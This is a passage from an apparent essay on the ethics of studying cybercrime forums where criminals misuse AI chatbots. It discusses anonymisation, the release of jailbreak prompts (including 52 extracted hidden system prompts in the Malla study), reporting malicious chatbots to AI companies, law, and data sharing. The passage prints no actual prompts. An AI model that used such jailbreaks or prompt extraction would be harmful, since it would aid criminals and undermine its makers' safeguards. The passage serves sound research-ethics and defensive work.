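| Cui and colleagues | Replaced with labels | Printed | Named |

Dupont and colleagues asked a language model for a substitute "with similar features" to each username, so that readers would still get an idea of how members present themselves. But a false name doesn't protect a member if readers can find the original quotation by searching a named forum. Many of the posts were not in English, so translation gives some protection.

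Altered quotations protect people better than exact ones, but they are weaker evidence because readers can't check the original wording or see exactly how criminals phrase requests to a chatbot.

Leaving out quotations does not make people fully anonymous either. Sundriyal and colleagues reported only totals, partly because someone could identify prolific members by comparing their activity on different sites. But they also described 89 accounts active in nearly every part of the fraud trade, and suggested that police focus on well-connected members like these. They named the nine communities and published the definition they used to select the accounts, so anyone with a copy of the posts could identify those accounts.

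Researchers can also lose control of data during analysis. Hughes and colleagues avoided this by using only their own machines. Cui and colleagues wrote that they shared no data with outside parties, yet they classified sexual images of real people with tools from Hive and Google that normally run on those companies' servers. The companies may have agreed to delete the images, but the people in them had no say.

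### When publication helps criminals

Dittrich and colleagues warn that criminals read published research, and that the resulting harm can outweigh the benefits. A paper that describes a criminal tool may advertise the tool, teach readers how to build one, or show the tool's maker how to avoid detection.

The jailbreak prompts in the Malla study are a difficult case. Lin and colleagues released 182 of them, which developers could use to test and improve their defences. Of these, 127 were already on public websites and three came from the products' source code. The researchers had worked out the other 52 from chatbots whose makers had hidden the instructions. Publishing those 52 gave new material to criminals as well as defenders. Researchers could reduce the risk by sending hidden prompts to the affected companies first and publishing them only after they stop working.

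Cui and colleagues considered leaving 4chan's name out of their paper because mentioning it might send visitors there. They named it because other researchers and journalists had already done so and because they wanted to support more specific policy proposals. They withheld the images but offered to share anonymised data about them with other researchers.

### Reporting to police and AI companies

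Researchers may come across a planned attack or a theft that the victim does not know about. The Department of Justice urges security practitioners to report ongoing or impending computer crime promptly. The British Society of Criminology says that people in Britain who learn of a crime generally have no legal duty to report it. The main exceptions are terrorism and, possibly, money laundering, where researchers may need legal advice. The society expects researchers to report suspected child abuse, even though it found no legal duty to do so.

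Researchers also can't promise complete confidentiality. British law gives them no special right to protect their sources, so a court can demand their data. A team that never collects usernames has less to hand over, but it can't warn anyone about a particular forum member.

A reasonable compromise is to decide in advance which threats the team will report, such as a planned attack on a named hospital, and otherwise give police only general findings. Sundriyal and colleagues planned to share their overall results with police and security contacts before publication. Researchers who routinely passed on names would in effect be working for the police, and an ethics committee that had approved a study of general patterns would have good reason to object.

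Reporting a product to an AI company is less intrusive than reporting a person. Lin and colleagues told OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta how criminals were using their models. They also told Poe and FlowGPT about the malicious chatbots on their sites, and Poe asked for the names. Even so, 87 of the 125 chatbots on Poe and 63 of the 73 on FlowGPT were still available as of March 2024, and the researchers had no clear evidence that their reports led to the others' removal.

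### How the law differs between countries

A forum's server, its members and the researchers studying it may be in different countries, so one project may have to follow several sets of laws. Unauthorised access is a crime in both Britain and the United States, but the Department of Justice says that some American laws apply abroad and others don't.

Data protection law affects British and European researchers even if they only read and copy forum posts. It covers information about any identifiable living person, which can include a username if someone could link it to its owner. Information about criminal offences gets extra protection. The law makes allowances for research, but researchers must still store the data securely and justify keeping it. The British Society of Criminology's statement refers to the Data Protection Act 1998, which Parliament replaced in 2018, so researchers need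 newer advice on the details.

Researchers have the least discretion over images of child sexual abuse. In the United States it is a crime to access them intentionally, even with good motives. The Department of Justice therefore excludes forums that trade in such images from its guidance. Researchers have to stay away from these forums unless they have official permission, as the Internet Watch Foundation does in Britain. On other forums, they can avoid collecting abuse images by saving only the text of posts, as the Cambridge centre's crawler does. The planned British exception for testing AI models would not give academics a general right to view abuse images.

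### Harm to researchers

Research ethics mostly concerns protecting the people under study. Conway (2021), in *Online Extremism and Terrorism Research Ethics*, argues that researchers' own online security, privacy and mental health deserve more attention. Forum researchers may see violent or sexual material for weeks, and members who discover their identity may harass them. The Department of Justice recommends using computers not connected to the organisation's network when communicating with criminals.

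Hughes and colleagues gave their researchers access to mental health support or debriefing. Cui and colleagues warned theirs that they would see sexual images, and let anyone who felt distressed take a break without penalty. These measures are sensible, but neither team reported whether anyone used them or whether they helped. A doctoral student whose thesis depends on the data may benefit more from having a second person share the reading than from the right to take a break.

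Sundriyal and colleagues suggest that AI agents could do the first round of sorting to reduce researchers' exposure to harmful material. This could also make the findings less complete, as happened when Hughes and colleagues let a language model choose threads.

### Should AI companies get the data?

Forum data would be useful to AI developers, but they can't easily get it. The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre shares CrimeBB with academics for research, under an agreement between their institution and the University of Cambridge, so a company's safety team can't simply download it. Companies can subscribe to a commercial platform such as Flare's, but outsiders can't check how these platforms collect and select posts. Academics can read the forums but not the AI companies' usage logs.

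If companies and academics shared more with each other, they could answer questions that neither can answer alone. If forum members say that a jailbreak stopped working after a week, the company could check when it last succeeded. If a company reports a rise in malware requests, academics could look for a similar rise on forums. Trend Micro's exchange with Google over Xanthorox shows how useful such sharing can be.

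The main risk to academics is a loss of independence. A team that relies on a company for logs or money may hesitate to publish findings that embarrass the company. For example, Hughes and colleagues argue that talk of extreme AI risks helps the industry attract investment, a claim that a sponsor might dislike. The British Society of Criminology advises researchers to agree on each side's obligations in writing beforehand and to avoid limits on what they may publish. Even if a contract protects the right to publish one paper, it can't guarantee that the company will provide access for the next.

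Forum members would lose privacy if an AI company matched their posts to its users' accounts. Researchers justify reading posts without consent partly by promising to study groups and not individuals. A company could break that promise without meaning to, because it knows things about its users that academics don't. Suppose a forum member posts a 300-word jailbreak under a false name, and the company finds that only one account had used those exact words before. The company would probably know who wrote the post, and could ban the account or report its owner to the police. The writer might be a criminal, but could also be a hobbyist. Members who heard about such matching might stop posting, which would make the archive less useful to everyone.

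Most of the benefits do not require companies to have the posts. The Cambridge centre, or a similar group, could search the archive on a developer's behalf and return only counts and short descriptions. It could offer the same service to every developer and publish the answers, so that no company could buy an advantage or hide an inconvenient result. Companies could also give academics totals from their logs, such as the number of accounts that tried a well-known jailbreak each month.

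Jailbreaks themselves are harder to share safely, because a company can still find the author in its logs after the username is removed. Researchers could test a jailbreak and tell the company only its type and whether it works. That would protect the author, but the company might need the exact wording to fix the problem. The case for handing over the jailbreak is strong if it gives access to seriously dangerous help, but not if it only makes a chatbot swear.
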